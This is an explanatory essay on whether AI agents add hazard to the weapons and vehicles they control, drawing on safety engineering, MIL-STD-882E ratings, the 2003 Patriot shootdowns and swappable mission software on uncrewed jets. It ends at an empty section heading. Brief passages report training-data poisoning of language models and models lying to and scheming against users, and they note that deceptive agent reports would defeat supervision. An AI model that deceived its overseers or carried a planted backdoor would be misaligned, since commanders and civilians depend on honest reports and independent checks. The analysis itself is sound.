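# Do AI agents add a hazard beyond the weapons and vehicles they control?

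## What does it mean to call an AI agent a component of a weapon or vehicle?

An AI agent is software built on a trained model that pursues a goal by choosing and carrying out actions with little or no step-by-step instruction. Some agents work only inside computer networks. Others control a platform, meaning a physical machine such as an aircraft, drone, ship, missile launcher or car. Writers disagree about where the danger lies when an agent controls a platform. The component view is that the agent is one part of a weapon or vehicle system and has no danger apart from that system, just as a steering column has none apart from a car. The distinct-hazard view is that AI agents create dangers that nobody could identify by examining the platforms alone.

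### The parts of one drone

A small attack drone has an airframe with motors and a battery, which determine how far and how fast it can fly. It carries an explosive charge of, say, one kilogram. A radio link sends the camera picture to a pilot some kilometres away and carries the pilot's commands back. A small onboard computer, called the flight controller, turns those commands into motor speeds and keeps the drone level. The flight controller has no information about targets. The last part is mission autonomy software, which decides what an uncrewed vehicle does on a task. Many drones don't have this software because a pilot makes those decisions.

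A builder can add mission software without changing anything else. The software processes the camera image, picks out an object and sends the flight controller the same kind of commands that the pilot used to send.

How much of a weapon's or vehicle's operation the software takes over varies a great deal. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026), a survey of military AI by engineers and philosophers, describes three levels. With "last mile" autonomy, people choose the area and the kind of target and the software completes the attack, or the software takes over only when jamming cuts the radio link. The Ukrainian firm TAF Drones sells a module for use when the link is jammed. With full mission autonomy, the software receives a broad goal and plans the attack itself. In a swarm, software coordinates many machines at once. Software that plans a whole mission is plainly an agent,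 but a tracking module that holds a drone on course for its last few seconds barely counts as one.

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by a human operator. The definition covers any weapon with this ability, however its software works, including weapons with no trained model. Wood and colleagues point out that such weapons have existed for decades, citing examples such as the American Shrike and the Israeli Harpy, missiles that home in on radar stations. Not every platform with an agent on board, armed or unarmed, meets the definition. For example, a camera drone flown by an agent is not an autonomous weapon system because it does not attack targets.

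In safety engineering, a hazard is a condition that could lead to death, injury or damage, such as an armed drone aimed at the wrong vehicle on a street. Its severity is how bad the worst credible outcome would be, regardless of how likely that outcome is. A better camera only makes a strike on the wrong vehicle less likely, while a smaller explosive charge only makes it less severe.

### Three claims inside the component view

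The political scientist Michael Horowitz has given the component view its shortest form, that AI is not a weapon, and the safety engineer Nancy Leveson makes a related argument about software in general. Spelled out, the view contains three claims:

- The severity claim: the platform sets the worst possible harm. One kilogram of explosive has the same blast whether a pilot or a program aims it.
- The likelihood claim: the agent changes only how likely or how efficient that harm is.
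- The regulation claim: rules should therefore attach to the platform and its use.

The "therefore" makes the claims look like steps in one proof, but each can be true while the other two are false.

Suppose a drone's software has learned to recognise troop carriers but, because of a quirk in its training pictures, also treats ambulances of a certain shape as troop carriers. No strike exceeds what one kilogram of explosive can do, so the severity claim holds. The likelihood claim fails because the software has introduced systematic attacks on ambulances, which did not happen in any form when trained pilots flew the drone. The regulation claim also fails because the fault is in the recognition model. Testing the model might reveal it, but a rule about charges, airframes or permitted targets would not.

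If the drone flies near a tank of chlorine, its small charge could kill far more people than the blast alone would. The worst outcome then depends on the surroundings, so the severity claim is false. A human pilot could also hit the tank, so if the agent changes only the probability of hitting it, the likelihood claim is true. The regulation claim may still be false, because if one maker's program runs on forty models of drone, inspecting the program once might work better than writing forty sets of rules.

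The regulation claim can also be true even if the others are false. Agents might coordinate a thousand drones into an attack that no single drone could make, and commit errors that no pilot would. It could still be wise to regulate the hardware, since inspectors can count and seal explosives, while anyone who has a program can copy it. We therefore can't conclude much about law from an argument about blast radius, or infer from a case for regulating weapons that the software in them is harmless.

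### Added hazard and its baseline

The useful quantity for comparing the two views is added hazard: the difference in expected or worst-case harm between a platform run by an AI agent and the same platform run by people or older automation. Written out:

added hazard = H(platform with agent) − H(platform with baseline controller)

For expected harm, H is the sum of each possible outcome's harm multiplied by its probability. For worst-case harm, H is the harm of the worst credible outcome, whatever its probability. An agent that prevents many small accidents but makes one very large accident possible can lower expected harm while raising worst-case harm.

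The baseline for measuring the hazard an AI agent adds has to be a machine in use. Compared with an idle drone, every controller looks dangerous, even a careful pilot, because that comparison measures the danger of flying an armed drone at all. For the attack drone, the right baseline is the pilot with the radio link, including the flights on which jamming cuts the link. For an anti-radar missile, it is the older seeker, which already picked its own target. For a car, it is usually a human driver.

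Whether an agent adds a hazard also depends on whether we measure it per flight or per month. Suppose, with invented figures, that pilots strike the wrong target on 3 flights in 100 and an agent does so on 2. The agent lowers the hazard per flight. But if a shortage of pilots had limited a unit to 100 flights a month, and agents let it fly 1,000, wrong strikes would rise from 3 a month to 20. Agents could therefore make the weapon safer on each flight and still make the war more dangerous for civilians.

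Weapons also make added hazard harder to measure, because some of the harm they cause is intended. A hit on an enemy vehicle is a success for the commander, even though it causes death and damage. Anyone who estimates added hazard therefore needs to specify whether the figure covers all harm or only unintended harm.

An AI agent can add hazard by making harm more frequent, increasing its scale, or causing a new kind of harm.

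In the simplest case, the software causes harm more often because it makes mistakes that the pilot or the older automation would have made less often. Wood and colleagues raise this worry about the Cheongeom, a South Korean anti-tank missile whose recognition algorithm learned from more than 800,000 image frames. They calculate that those frames would make less than ten hours of film. The comparison is suggestive at best, because developers probably chose the stills with care, as Wood and colleagues allow, and varied stills hold more information than continuous footage. An error rate from realistic tests, compared with a human gunner's, would settle the matter.

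Harm can increase without a new weapon or a higher error rate. Sullivan (2026), in *Military AI as 'Abnormal' Technology*, gives an example from Gaza, where Israeli forces used AI tools called Lavender and the Gospel to identify targets, and the number identified rose from 50 a year to 100 a day. Sullivan, who teaches law at the US Military Academy, assumes for the sake of argument that every target was lawful. The law of armed conflict weighs expected civilian harm against military advantage one strike at a time and sets no limit on the total, so a longer list of lawful targets permits more civilian deaths. These tools recommend targets and do not fly anything, and outsiders cannot check how accurate they were. But the bombs were the same, so the example still shows that the scale of harm can grow without more powerful weapons. Shared software can also increase harm through common-cause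 failure, in which one fault makes many machines fail together because they share a part or program. A faulty update can endanger every drone that receives it, whereas a tired pilot endangers one flight.

A harm is new in kind if nothing like it could happen under the old controller. Wood and colleagues cite research in which as few as 250 poisoned items in the training data were enough to compromise a large language model, the type of model behind chatbots. An enemy can bribe or deceive human pilots, but can't compromise them by planting text on the internet years before they enlist. Swarms may also create a new kind of harm. Programs that learn to cooperate over many simulated battles may settle on behaviour that people can neither predict nor reconstruct afterwards, which would make human supervision largely ineffective.

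Not all of these possibilities count against the component view. The likelihood claim allows for more frequent harm but not for harm of a new kind. Whether larger-scale harm counts against the view is disputed, partly because "platform" can mean one drone or the whole fleet. A coordinated attack by a thousand drones exceeds the ceiling of one drone but falls within the fleet's.

The hazard an agent adds can also be negative, because people make mistakes when they control weapons. Sullivan reports that military researchers attributed about half of the incidents of civilian harm between 2007 and 2012 to misidentification. An agent that confused civilians with fighters less often than people do, and flew no more missions, would make the same weapon less hazardous.

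### Who holds which view, and why

The writers closest to the component view hold only parts of it. For civilian uses, the closest are Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton. Their *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) compares AI with electricity and the internet and treats it as a tool that people can and should keep under control.

One of Narayanan and Kapoor's reasons is that a model asked for a persuasive email cannot tell whether the sender is a marketer or a fraudster. The harm depends on what happens to the email next, so they would put the main defences there, in email filters, browsers and staff training. Another reason is that they expect organisations to test a system on minor tasks before trusting it with serious ones. If a robot broke traffic laws to fetch paperclips faster, they expect it would be shut down and redesigned.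 In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they add that many limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system, so improving its design cannot remove them. On the attack drone, such limits would include the size of the charge and an arming switch that only a person can reach.

All this supports the regulation claim more than the other two. Narayanan and Kapoor want regulators to focus more on how people use AI than on how companies develop it. They do not argue that hardware limits the harm. They also leave military AI out of the essay, though they agree it is a concern. For accidents with otherwise benign AI, they think the right comparison is nuclear power, not nuclear weapons, because a country that skimps on safety suffers most of the damage itself.

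Sullivan starts from that last point in arguing against extending their view to armies. A hospital or a bank that adopts a bad system faces lawsuits and damage to its reputation. When an army does, much of the harm falls on taxpayers and on civilians on the battlefield, and secrecy keeps outsiders from finding the faults. Armies also have rivals to fear, and in its strategy for speeding up AI adoption, as Sullivan quotes it, the Pentagon treats delay as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment", meaning an imperfect match between what a system does and what its makers or users intend. These pressures don't make the agent dangerous apart from its platform, but they undercut the expectation that patient testing will catch bad components before they reach the field. The case for treating AI as a tool relies heavily on that expectation.

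The journalist Derek Thompson raises a different objection. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), he accepts much of the economic argument but holds that AI brings risks its own developers cannot foresee, which could justify extraordinary limits on what companies may release. Kapoor and Narayanan reply in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026). They concede that slow adoption by organisations gives no protection against misuse, because an attacker need not wait for it. But they argue that controls on nuclear weapons have worked to a degree because a bomb needs enriched uranium, whereas AI has no such physical ingredient, and they expect rivals to match the leading models within months. For biological weapons, they would therefore guard the materials and equipment. The same reasoning applied to the drone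 would favour controlling explosives rather than software, though such controls would do little about a state that makes its own explosives.

Wood and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by arguing that "AI" names too many things to have risks of its own. They sort military uses into decision support, autonomous weapons, process optimisation (maintenance, refuelling, war games) and bureaucracy, each with different problems. A face-recognition system may be ethnically biased, a system that transcribes intercepted radio may misread a local dialect, and a chatbot that summarises regulations may replace a legal term with an everyday synonym. Following the defence analyst Paul Scharre, they describe AI as an enabling technology like electricity or the internal combustion engine, and conclude that debate and regulation should address particular systems in particular uses.

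That supports one half of the regulation claim. It ties rules to concrete systems, but those systems include their software, and Wood and colleagues list hazards that belong to the software, such as swarm behaviour that operators cannot follow. They also warn that as combat speeds up, commanders may see the human in the loop as a bottleneck and reduce that person's role. The engine analogy can support either view. An engine is a component, but engines also made possible the tank and the bomber, which nobody could have assessed by inspecting carts and gliders.

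Annett and Giordano (2026), two writers at the US National Defense University who speak for themselves and not for the university, go furthest in the opposite direction. Their paper, *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, describes military AI as "a reconfiguration of agency", meaning a change in who or what shapes decisions about force. Their reasons are that AI shortens the time between detecting something and responding to it, which leaves less room for political control, and that it filters information, so commanders choose among the options a program has ranked and may never see the rest. They add that armed forces come to depend on sound data and models, which gives enemies a new target because they can corrupt the data without firing a shot.

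If Annett and Giordano are right, the likelihood claim is false for command systems. When a program shows an officer ten possible targets but omits an eleventh object that would have revealed the other ten as a refugee convoy, the properties of the explosive explain very little of what went wrong. But the essay is short, offers no cases or measurements, and deals mainly with the networks that inform commanders. It is unclear how far its reasons apply to software that steers a single drone. Its remedies are also addressed to people. Annett and Giordano would keep commanders responsible for AI-influenced decisions and have military doctrine state where AI may inform or speed up a decision to use force.

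## Where do safety engineers locate the danger when software is in control?

Since computers began to control dangerous machinery directly around 1980, safety engineers have had to decide how much of the danger to attribute to the program. Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who has worked on the problem for about forty years, places the danger in the whole system, meaning the machine, its software, its operators and its surroundings, rather than in the software alone. Her account of how accidents happen explains how a new controller can make an unchanged machine more dangerous, even though her position sounds like the component view.

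### Software releases only bits

In a Communications of the ACM column on common mistakes about software and safety, Leveson argues that software itself can't be unsafe. It can't hurt anyone until somebody connects it to something that can, because physical harm usually takes physical energy and a program has none to release. A program sends out bits, which a motor, a valve or a firing circuit turns into movement, a leak or an explosion.

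Her example is the guidance software of the European rocket Ariane 4, which was safe on that rocket. Engineers reused it in Ariane 5 and lost the rocket and its cargo on the first flight. Ariane 5 picked up sideways speed faster than Ariane 4, and a number in the old program grew too large for the space reserved for it. Nobody could have found that danger from the program alone, without knowing how the new rocket would fly.

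The argument is sound, but it isn't enough to establish the component view. By the same reasoning, a program can't be safe by itself either, so an engineer can infer little about its safety on one drone from a good record on another. The argument also applies to people. A pilot's decisions release no energy until an aircraft carries them out, but the choice of pilot still affects how dangerous the aircraft is. Leveson herself treats both people and programs as controllers that send commands to a physical process.

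Leveson's word "usually" also allows for exceptions. In *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004), she pointed out that most accident models assume harm comes from uncontrolled energy, but that missing or false information can also lead to unacceptable physical, scientific or financial losses.

### Accidents in which nothing breaks

Engineers traditionally explained an accident as a chain of events that usually included a failed part or a human mistake. Leveson argues that this explanation works for simple machines but doesn't account for a growing number of accidents in which every part does what its designers intended. The sociologist Charles Perrow called these system accidents.

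In one accident, at a chemical plant in England, a computer controlled the flow of catalyst into a reactor and of cooling water to a condenser. Its programmers had instructions to make it hold every setting and sound an alarm if anything went wrong. One day a sensor reported low oil in a gearbox just after the computer had added catalyst and begun to increase the cooling water. The computer sounded the alarm and held the settings, so the water stayed at a trickle. The reactor overheated and discharged its contents into the air.

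The program had followed its instructions exactly. The danger came from applying a sensible rule for handling faults when the reaction needed more water. An operator who understood the reaction might have kept opening the valve. If so, the computer had added a hazard, even though the reactor itself was unchanged.

Leveson's accident model treats safety as a problem of control rather than of component reliability. A controller compares a machine's state with a goal and sends a command. An actuator, such as a motor, carries it out, and sensors report the result. To choose the right command, the controller needs a model of the machine's current state, which may be a picture in a pilot's head or a set of values in a program. Leveson considers a wrong model the most common cause of unsafe commands. For example, a pilot who doesn't realise that the aircraft has stalled won't act to recover, and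 a weapon controller that classifies friendly troops as enemies will fire on them.

The model also includes the organisations that set the limits controllers work within. Before the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal in India, Union Carbide and its Indian subsidiary had cut refrigeration, maintenance and staff. Leveson argues that by then almost any slip could have caused the disaster, so blaming one worker's error explains little.

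Extra safeguards can cause accidents too. When NASA tested an experimental aircraft with two versions of its control software, every software problem in flight came from the part that managed the two versions, which engineers had added to protect against software errors. The simpler control software worked perfectly. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) gives a mechanical example from 1966, when a piece of zirconium installed as an extra safety feature in the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted.

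This matters for AI agents such as mission software that takes over flying the attack drone from the previous section while the pilot stays on as supervisor. The pilot and the software each have a model of the scene, and the two models can differ. The pilot may believe the software is tracking a truck when it is tracking the car beside the truck. Neither the pilot-flown drone nor the software on a test bench has this hazard.

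### How the US military rates software

American weapons engineers follow the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), a standard they usually call MIL-STD-882E. It covers unintentional harm, which it calls mishaps, so a missile hitting the intended enemy is not a mishap.

Engineers begin by listing the hazards of the whole system and placing each in one of four severity categories:

- Catastrophic: a death, a permanent total disability, irreversible and significant environmental damage, or a loss of at least $10 million.
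- Critical: a permanent partial disability, injuries or illness that may put at least three people in hospital, reversible but significant environmental damage, or a loss of $1 million to $10 million.
- Marginal: an injury or illness that costs at least one working day, moderate and reversible environmental damage, or a loss of $100,000 to $1 million.
- Negligible: anything less.

For hardware, safety engineers then estimate how probable the mishap is and use a table to look up the risk level for that severity and probability. A catastrophic mishap that is likely to happen sometime in the life of an item counts as a high risk.

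Software failures are hard to predict from past failure rates. A manufacturer can run a thousand pumps, count the failures and predict how the next thousand will behave. But programs don't wear out, and every copy has the same flaws. A program can run for years without failing, then fail on every machine that encounters the conditions that trigger a flaw, which makes it a source of common-cause failure. The Department of Defense therefore considers the probability that a single software function will fail "difficult at best" to determine, and rules out basing it on historical data.

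In a harsher column in Communications of the ACM, Leveson writes that she has examined hundreds of accident reports, and that nearly every system in them had a probability estimate that implied the accident would not happen. Testing can't supply reliable probabilities either, because software can have too many states to check. By one estimate, TCAS, a system that warns pilots of possible collisions, has 10^40 possible states. A computer that checked a billion states a second would need far longer than the age of the universe to check them all.

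So engineers replace probability with the amount of control that the software has over dangerous hardware. There are five control categories:

- Category 1, autonomous: the software controls the hardware, and nothing can detect a problem and step in before a mishap.
- Category 2, semi-autonomous: the software controls the hardware, but an independent safety mechanism has time to intervene. This category also includes displays that require an operator to act immediately.
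- Category 3, redundant fault tolerant: the software issues a command that a person or another device must complete, or it supplies critical information for critical decisions. Several independent safeguards must stand behind it.
- Category 4, influential: the software gives operators information that they use in decisions, but they don't have to act on it to avoid a mishap.
- Category 5, no safety impact: the software neither controls dangerous hardware nor supplies information that matters for safety.

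A matrix combines the control category with the severity category to give a criticality index from 1 to 5, where 1 calls for the most work:

| Control category | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Autonomous | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 Semi-autonomous | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 Redundant fault tolerant | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 Influential | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 No safety impact | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

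At index 5, engineers need to do no further work. At index 4, they must run tests aimed at safety. At index 3, they must test in more depth and also analyse the software's requirements and its architecture, meaning how its main parts fit together. At index 2, they must also analyse the detailed design, and at index 1, the code. If a project skips work that index 1 requires, it must record the software's contribution to risk as high, and the project's manager must either pay for the work or ask for formal acceptance of that risk.

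The index measures how much engineers need to find out about the software, and the standard warns that it does not measure risk. Well-tested software at index 1 may cause fewer accidents than carelessly developed software at index 3.

### One missile under different programs

If a software function releases a missile and a wrong release could kill someone, the severity is catastrophic. Whitford (2015), in *MIL-STD-882E Software System Safety Tutorial*, notes that software failures usually get this rating in the weapon and combat systems he works with. The severity column of the matrix therefore rarely changes for weapons, so the control category determines the index.

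If the software only informs the missile's operator, it falls in category 4 and scores 3. If it issues the release command but a person must complete it with a separate switch, it falls in category 3 and scores 2. If it fires the missile on its own, it scores 1. Only the software that fires on its own needs an analysis of its code, even though the missile, its warhead and the worst outcome are the same in all three cases.

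A score of 3 applies to fewer programs than it seems to. A display that tells an operator to act immediately belongs in category 2 and scores 1. Software that supplies critical information for a critical decision belongs in category 3 and scores 2. Whitford points out that category 4, which scores 3, covers only "safety-related" information, a term the standard reserves for marginal and negligible mishaps. On a strict reading, a program that recommends targets for a lethal weapon would therefore score 1 or 2, even though it does not fire the weapon.

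Software that fires on its own scores 1 when the worst outcome is catastrophic, even if an independent safety mechanism, such as a stop button, has time to intervene. If the worst outcome were only critical, the stop button would change the score from 1 to 2, the less serious rating.

The matrix also can't compare the danger of weapons of different sizes, though engineers can use it to decide how closely to examine a controller. Its top severity category starts at one death, so a drone with one kilogram of explosive falls in the same category as a missile that could destroy an apartment block.

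The example only partly supports the component view. Engineers judge severity from the physical system and its surroundings, which fits the claim that the platform sets the worst possible harm. But they do not treat the controller as just another part whose risk can be inferred from the platform. The same missile requires very different amounts of work depending on what the software may do, so a rule that covered only the missile would miss what the standard is meant to capture.

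### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is an American air-defence system. Its radar tracks aircraft and missiles, its computer classifies them by features such as speed, height and path, and its launchers fire interceptors. Crews can run it in a semi-automatic mode, in which a person decides to fire, or an automatic mode, in which the computer decides. In 2003 the computer used rules that people had written, not a trained model, so Patriot is an example of the older automation to compare with an AI agent.

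On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado that was returning to base, killing both crew members. The battery's computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radar missile diving towards it. The British Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry reported in 2004 that the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, believed they were under attack and fired. A day later, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, and the pilot fired at the radar and damaged it, but nobody was hurt.

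On 2 April, a Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq and killed its pilot, bringing the death toll to three. According to Paul Scharre's book *Army of None* (2018), the Patriot display showed an incoming ballistic missile that did not exist, and headquarters ordered the unit to ready its launchers. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired once the launchers were ready.

The British board found several causes for the loss of the Tornado. The rules for recognising anti-radar missiles covered many types from around the world and were too broad for the threat from Iraq. The battery's main communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had no wider picture of the traffic overhead. The equipment that should have identified the Tornado as friendly did not work, probably because of a fault on the aircraft. The crew had been trained to react quickly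 and to trust the system. The board thought that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as it changed course.

In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance. It criticised the unreliable identification of friendly aircraft, the poor exchange of information between air-defence units and a way of operating that relied too heavily on automation. It also noted that the scale of the war created millions of chances for a very rare error, with allied aircraft flying about 41,000 missions in an area with some sixty Patriot units.

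The automation contributed a false classification of the Tornado, the kind of wrong model of the situation that Leveson describes, and the crew accepted it. The automation did not make the missile more powerful, and a crew firing by hand could have destroyed the same aircraft.

A person completed the command to shoot down the Tornado, which points to category 3. But category 3 assumes redundant sources of information, and the battery had no working link and no working identification, so the crew could hardly check the software independently. The software was therefore closer to category 2 or even category 1 that night, although its code had not changed. Engineers choose a control category when they design a system, and that choice can turn out wrong if equipment such as a radio is missing when the system is used.

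It is harder to tell whether Patriot's automation added hazard overall. Ballistic missiles arrive too fast for a crew to track and intercept by hand, and Patriot units intercepted several Iraqi ones in the same war. People also misjudge what they see in combat. Dulac and colleagues cite the USS *Vincennes*, an American warship whose crew mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacker in 1988 and shot it down, killing 290 people. The ship's computer correctly recorded the airliner as climbing, but crew members reported it was descending. An AI agent that classified aircraft more accurately than Patriot or the *Vincennes* crew did could reduce the hazard.

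### What the ratings take for granted

To use the matrix, engineers need to know in advance what the software does. Whitford recommends naming each function with a verb and an object, such as "arm the warhead". "Perform a missile engagement" is too broad to analyse, while "close the relay" is too narrow. Engineers then consider nine ways each function could fail, such as not operating, operating when nobody wanted it to, operating too early or too late, failing to stop, or sending false data. They derive limits from these possible failures. In one of Whitford's examples, a launcher accepts launch commands only after the weapon control system has put it in tactical mode, and lets operators select no more than two missiles at a time.

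This method suits an autopilot, which holds a heading, a height and a speed, because engineers can list those functions and trace each command to a rule. It does not suit a large language model that runs a mission through software tools, since the same process that summarizes the weather can also produce a flight plan, a description of a target or a command to another program. The model's function is something like "carry out the operator's request", which is even broader than the example that Whitford rejects. A list of functions would also leave out anything an agent does beyond the functions it was given.

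Paul Scharre expects armed forces to use AI agents over the next few years for work ranging from maintenance to offensive cyber operations. CNAS's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026), a summary of his essay in *Foreign Policy*, notes that the United States struck more than 13,000 targets in its war on Iran and used AI to help plan operations. Scharre is concerned about general-purpose systems such as language models as well as autonomous weapons. He warns that these general-purpose systems have "novel failure modes", that attackers can manipulate them, and that some have lied to and schemed against their users in demonstrations.

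Deception would be especially serious for the control categories because categories 2 and 3 depend on a check that is independent of the software. A supervisor who learns about a mission only from the agent's own reports has no such check, and those reports might be misleading in ways that favour the agent's plan. The crew that shot down the Tornado also had no independent check. This worry applies mainly to agents that plan and communicate. A small image-recognition model that guides a drone for its last few seconds may well pick the wrong vehicle, but it can't produce a false account of what happened.

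Engineers also need to trace behaviour to its source. At index 1 they must analyse the code, which makes sense when the code contains the rules. But a trained model's code is mostly arithmetic, and its behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers set during training. An engineer could read every line of the code and still not know whether the model would attack an ambulance.

Green (2023), in *Determining Safety Risks for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML) Enabled Systems*, quotes the cover letter of a 2021 draft revision of the standard, which calls the existing guidance on AI "woefully lacking". According to the letter, this is because software safety analysis has long assumed that software is deterministic, meaning that it always gives the same output for the same input. This explains only part of the difficulty. Engineers can run many trained models so that the same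 picture always gets the same answer, but they lack a rule that explains the answer and lets them predict the answer for a slightly different picture.

Leveson's own advice is also less adequate for trained models. In the hundreds of software accidents she has studied, the cause was almost always a flawed requirement, and none came from a faulty implementation of requirements that were correct, complete and safe. In Communications of the ACM, she therefore tells engineers to concentrate on getting the safety requirements right. A requirement such as "do not attack ambulances" is easy to write, but training a model doesn't guarantee that it will comply. Failures to implement sound requirements, which were absent from her forty years of cases, could therefore become common.

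Engineers can put limits around the model. For example, a short conventional program can enforce Whitford's launcher rules whatever commands the agent sends, and engineers can analyse that program completely. Dulac and colleagues point out that a shipbuilder can provide lifeboats without predicting every way a ship might sink. Limits work best for things a simple program can measure, such as the number of missiles, the time or the boundaries of an area, and much less well for the identity of a target. A safeguard that stopped attacks on ambulances would have to recognise ambulances, which would probably require another trained model with errors of its own.

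### A slow revision

The standard still has no method for this. The Pentagon issued Change 1 to MIL-STD-882E on 27 September 2023, but its purpose was to reduce civilian harm. Hales (2023), in *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status*, lists the edits, which include defining civilian harm and adding it to the requirements that engineers must identify. The policy behind the change gives examples of features that could protect civilians, such as a way to abort an attack after launch and a warhead with adjustable power. These features all modify the weapon, and they would help whether a person or an agent had fired it.

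The 2021 draft, which would have become version F, included AI. According to Green, it described some safety tasks for contractors, but its criticality matrix for AI was unfinished. A Pentagon working group then looked for an outside standard to replace MIL-STD-882E. It identified 31 possibilities, found only one worth a full evaluation and rejected that one too. DeLuca and Vega (2024), in *MIL-STD-882E*, reported 62 gaps in the existing standard and left open whether to adopt outside standards, cancel the military one or revise it. Version F does not appear to have come out since. In June 2026, GlobalSpec's catalogue entry, *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (2023), still listed Change 1 as current.

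Some military offices have started to develop their own methods. *Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI-Enabled Mission Software Applications* (Mutuel, 2024) outlines work at the US Army's Aviation and Missile Command, which wants to certify AI systems while fielding them quickly and with limited resources. Green describes a Navy engineer's proposal for fourteen tasks, from writing requirements to testing, that would give developers different degrees of confidence in an AI function. Such tasks could reveal gaps in training data that a code review would miss, but they do not make the model's behaviour traceable.

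The Department of the Air Force's (2026) rule of 1 May for its Arnold test complex still uses the 2012 control categories, relabelled with new letters. It suggests that engineers consider Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis, a method built on Leveson's accident model, for software and control systems. Engineers draw the control loops and ask when it would be dangerous for a controller to give, withhold or mistime each command. They need neither a failure probability nor the source code, so they can apply the method to a trained model as long as they can list its commands.

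The Arnold rule also limits how much credit engineers can give to human supervision. It puts the probability of human error in safety-critical work at between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10. When a project relies on a person as a major safeguard, engineers therefore cannot rate the mishap's probability below level C, which is "occasional" on the Department of Defense's scale. A catastrophic mishap at that level is a high risk. The rule covers test facilities, not weapons in combat, but if weapons engineers applied the same limit, a human check alone could not bring a lethal function below high risk.

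## How are AI agents fitted to existing weapons, and what do they change?

A safety rating covers one program in one machine, but armed forces are starting to buy programs and machines separately. The US Air Force is testing mission software from several companies on jets that other companies build. Ukrainian firms sell guidance modules that fit into a small drone's camera mount. In California, a start-up called Scout AI put a group of large AI models in charge of an off-road vehicle and its explosive drones. Each of these machines could also run with a pilot or a different program, which makes it easier to see what the agent itself changes.

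### Robot wingmen with interchangeable software

The Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft are uncrewed jets meant to work with crewed fighters. General Atomics and Anduril won contracts in 2024 and built the first two prototypes, the YFQ-42A and the YFQ-44A. Northrop Grumman has since entered the competition with the YFQ-48A.

Like the small attack drone with mission autonomy software, these aircraft run two layers of software. On the YFQ-42A, the flight software handles take-off and landing, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Air Force Integrates Open-Architecture for Mission Autonomy on CCAs* (2026). During the flight, if a person orders a patrol of an area, the mission software works out where to fly and when to turn, and the flight software moves the control surfaces.

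The two layers communicate through an interface that the government owns, the Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA). Because the standard is public, any company can write mission software for any aircraft that complies. Colonel John Dayton called this "mission autonomy sold separately" (Taylor, 2025, *Collaborative Combat Aircraft autonomy architecture, air vehicle being developed separately, official says*). If a manufacturer owned the interface, the Air Force would need that manufacturer for every software change. Dayton said that replacing the screens and controls through which people command the software used to take four months and now took less than five hours, though only in a laboratory.

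In February 2026 the U.S. Air Force announced that the arrangement worked on real aircraft. RTX Collins had installed its Sidekick software on the YFQ-42A, and Shield AI had installed its Hivemind software on Anduril's YFQ-44A. Defense One's *Flight tests validate mix-and-match approach to robot-wingman autonomy* reported that Hivemind had not yet flown on the YFQ-44A, although the Air Force's *Air Force validates open architecture, expands Collaborative Combat Aircraft ecosystem* gave the impression that both pairs were already flying. In the Sidekick flight, an operator on the ground sent commands to the software, and the YFQ-42A carried them out for more than four hours.

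On 24 February, the YFQ-44A flew under Hivemind and then switched to Anduril's own Lattice software without landing, Colonel Timothy Helfrich said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Anduril CCA Switches AI Pilots Midflight*. Lattice repeated the test points Hivemind had just completed, according to Joint Forces News' *YFQ-44A flies with mission autonomy software*. The Aviationist's *YFQ-44A CCA Tests Shield AI's Hivemind and Anduril's Lattice AIs* (2026) reports that the switch came within two days of a flight on which the jet carried an AIM-120 air-to-air missile. Hivemind has also flown a Northrop test aircraft through a combat patrol and attack manoeuvres, after which the aircraft switched back to Northrop's own software. Open Arsenal's *Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA)*, a government page that collects reports of these flights, says that Sidekick and Hivemind have each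 flown both the General Atomics and the Anduril jets.

These flights are good evidence that mission software can move between aircraft, but much weaker evidence about combat. The companies reported completing test points and did not report any targets chosen or missiles fired. The Air Force described the flights as semi-autonomous, and Jason Levin, an Anduril vice-president, expected an operational capability only by the end of the decade.

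The 24 February flight was also close to an ideal measurement of added hazard, because only the controller changed while the airframe, the weather and the test points stayed nearly the same. If one program had strayed closer to the edge of the test area than the other, the software would have caused the difference. Helfrich's public comments, however, were about how quickly the Air Force could now make changes.

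Moving software quickly between aircraft also risks repeating the mistake that destroyed Ariane 5, whose engineers reused a program written for a different rocket. A program tuned on one jet may rely on assumptions about turning and sensor range that are wrong for another, even when a standard interface guarantees that its commands arrive in the right format.

Open Arsenal says the Air Force will benefit from being able to send new behaviours and tactics to the whole uncrewed fleet at once. A bad update sent this way would lead to a common-cause failure, because the whole fleet would receive the same fault.

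Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Jensen, whose unit is developing tactics for the Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA), described its software as "essentially the pilot in the seat" in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *CCA's AI Pilots Step into the Spotlight*. The comparison fits the Air Force's plan to choose the airframe and the mission software in separate decisions. It also suggests that the software's danger, like a pilot's, can't be judged from the aircraft's manual.

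### Guidance modules on Ukrainian drones

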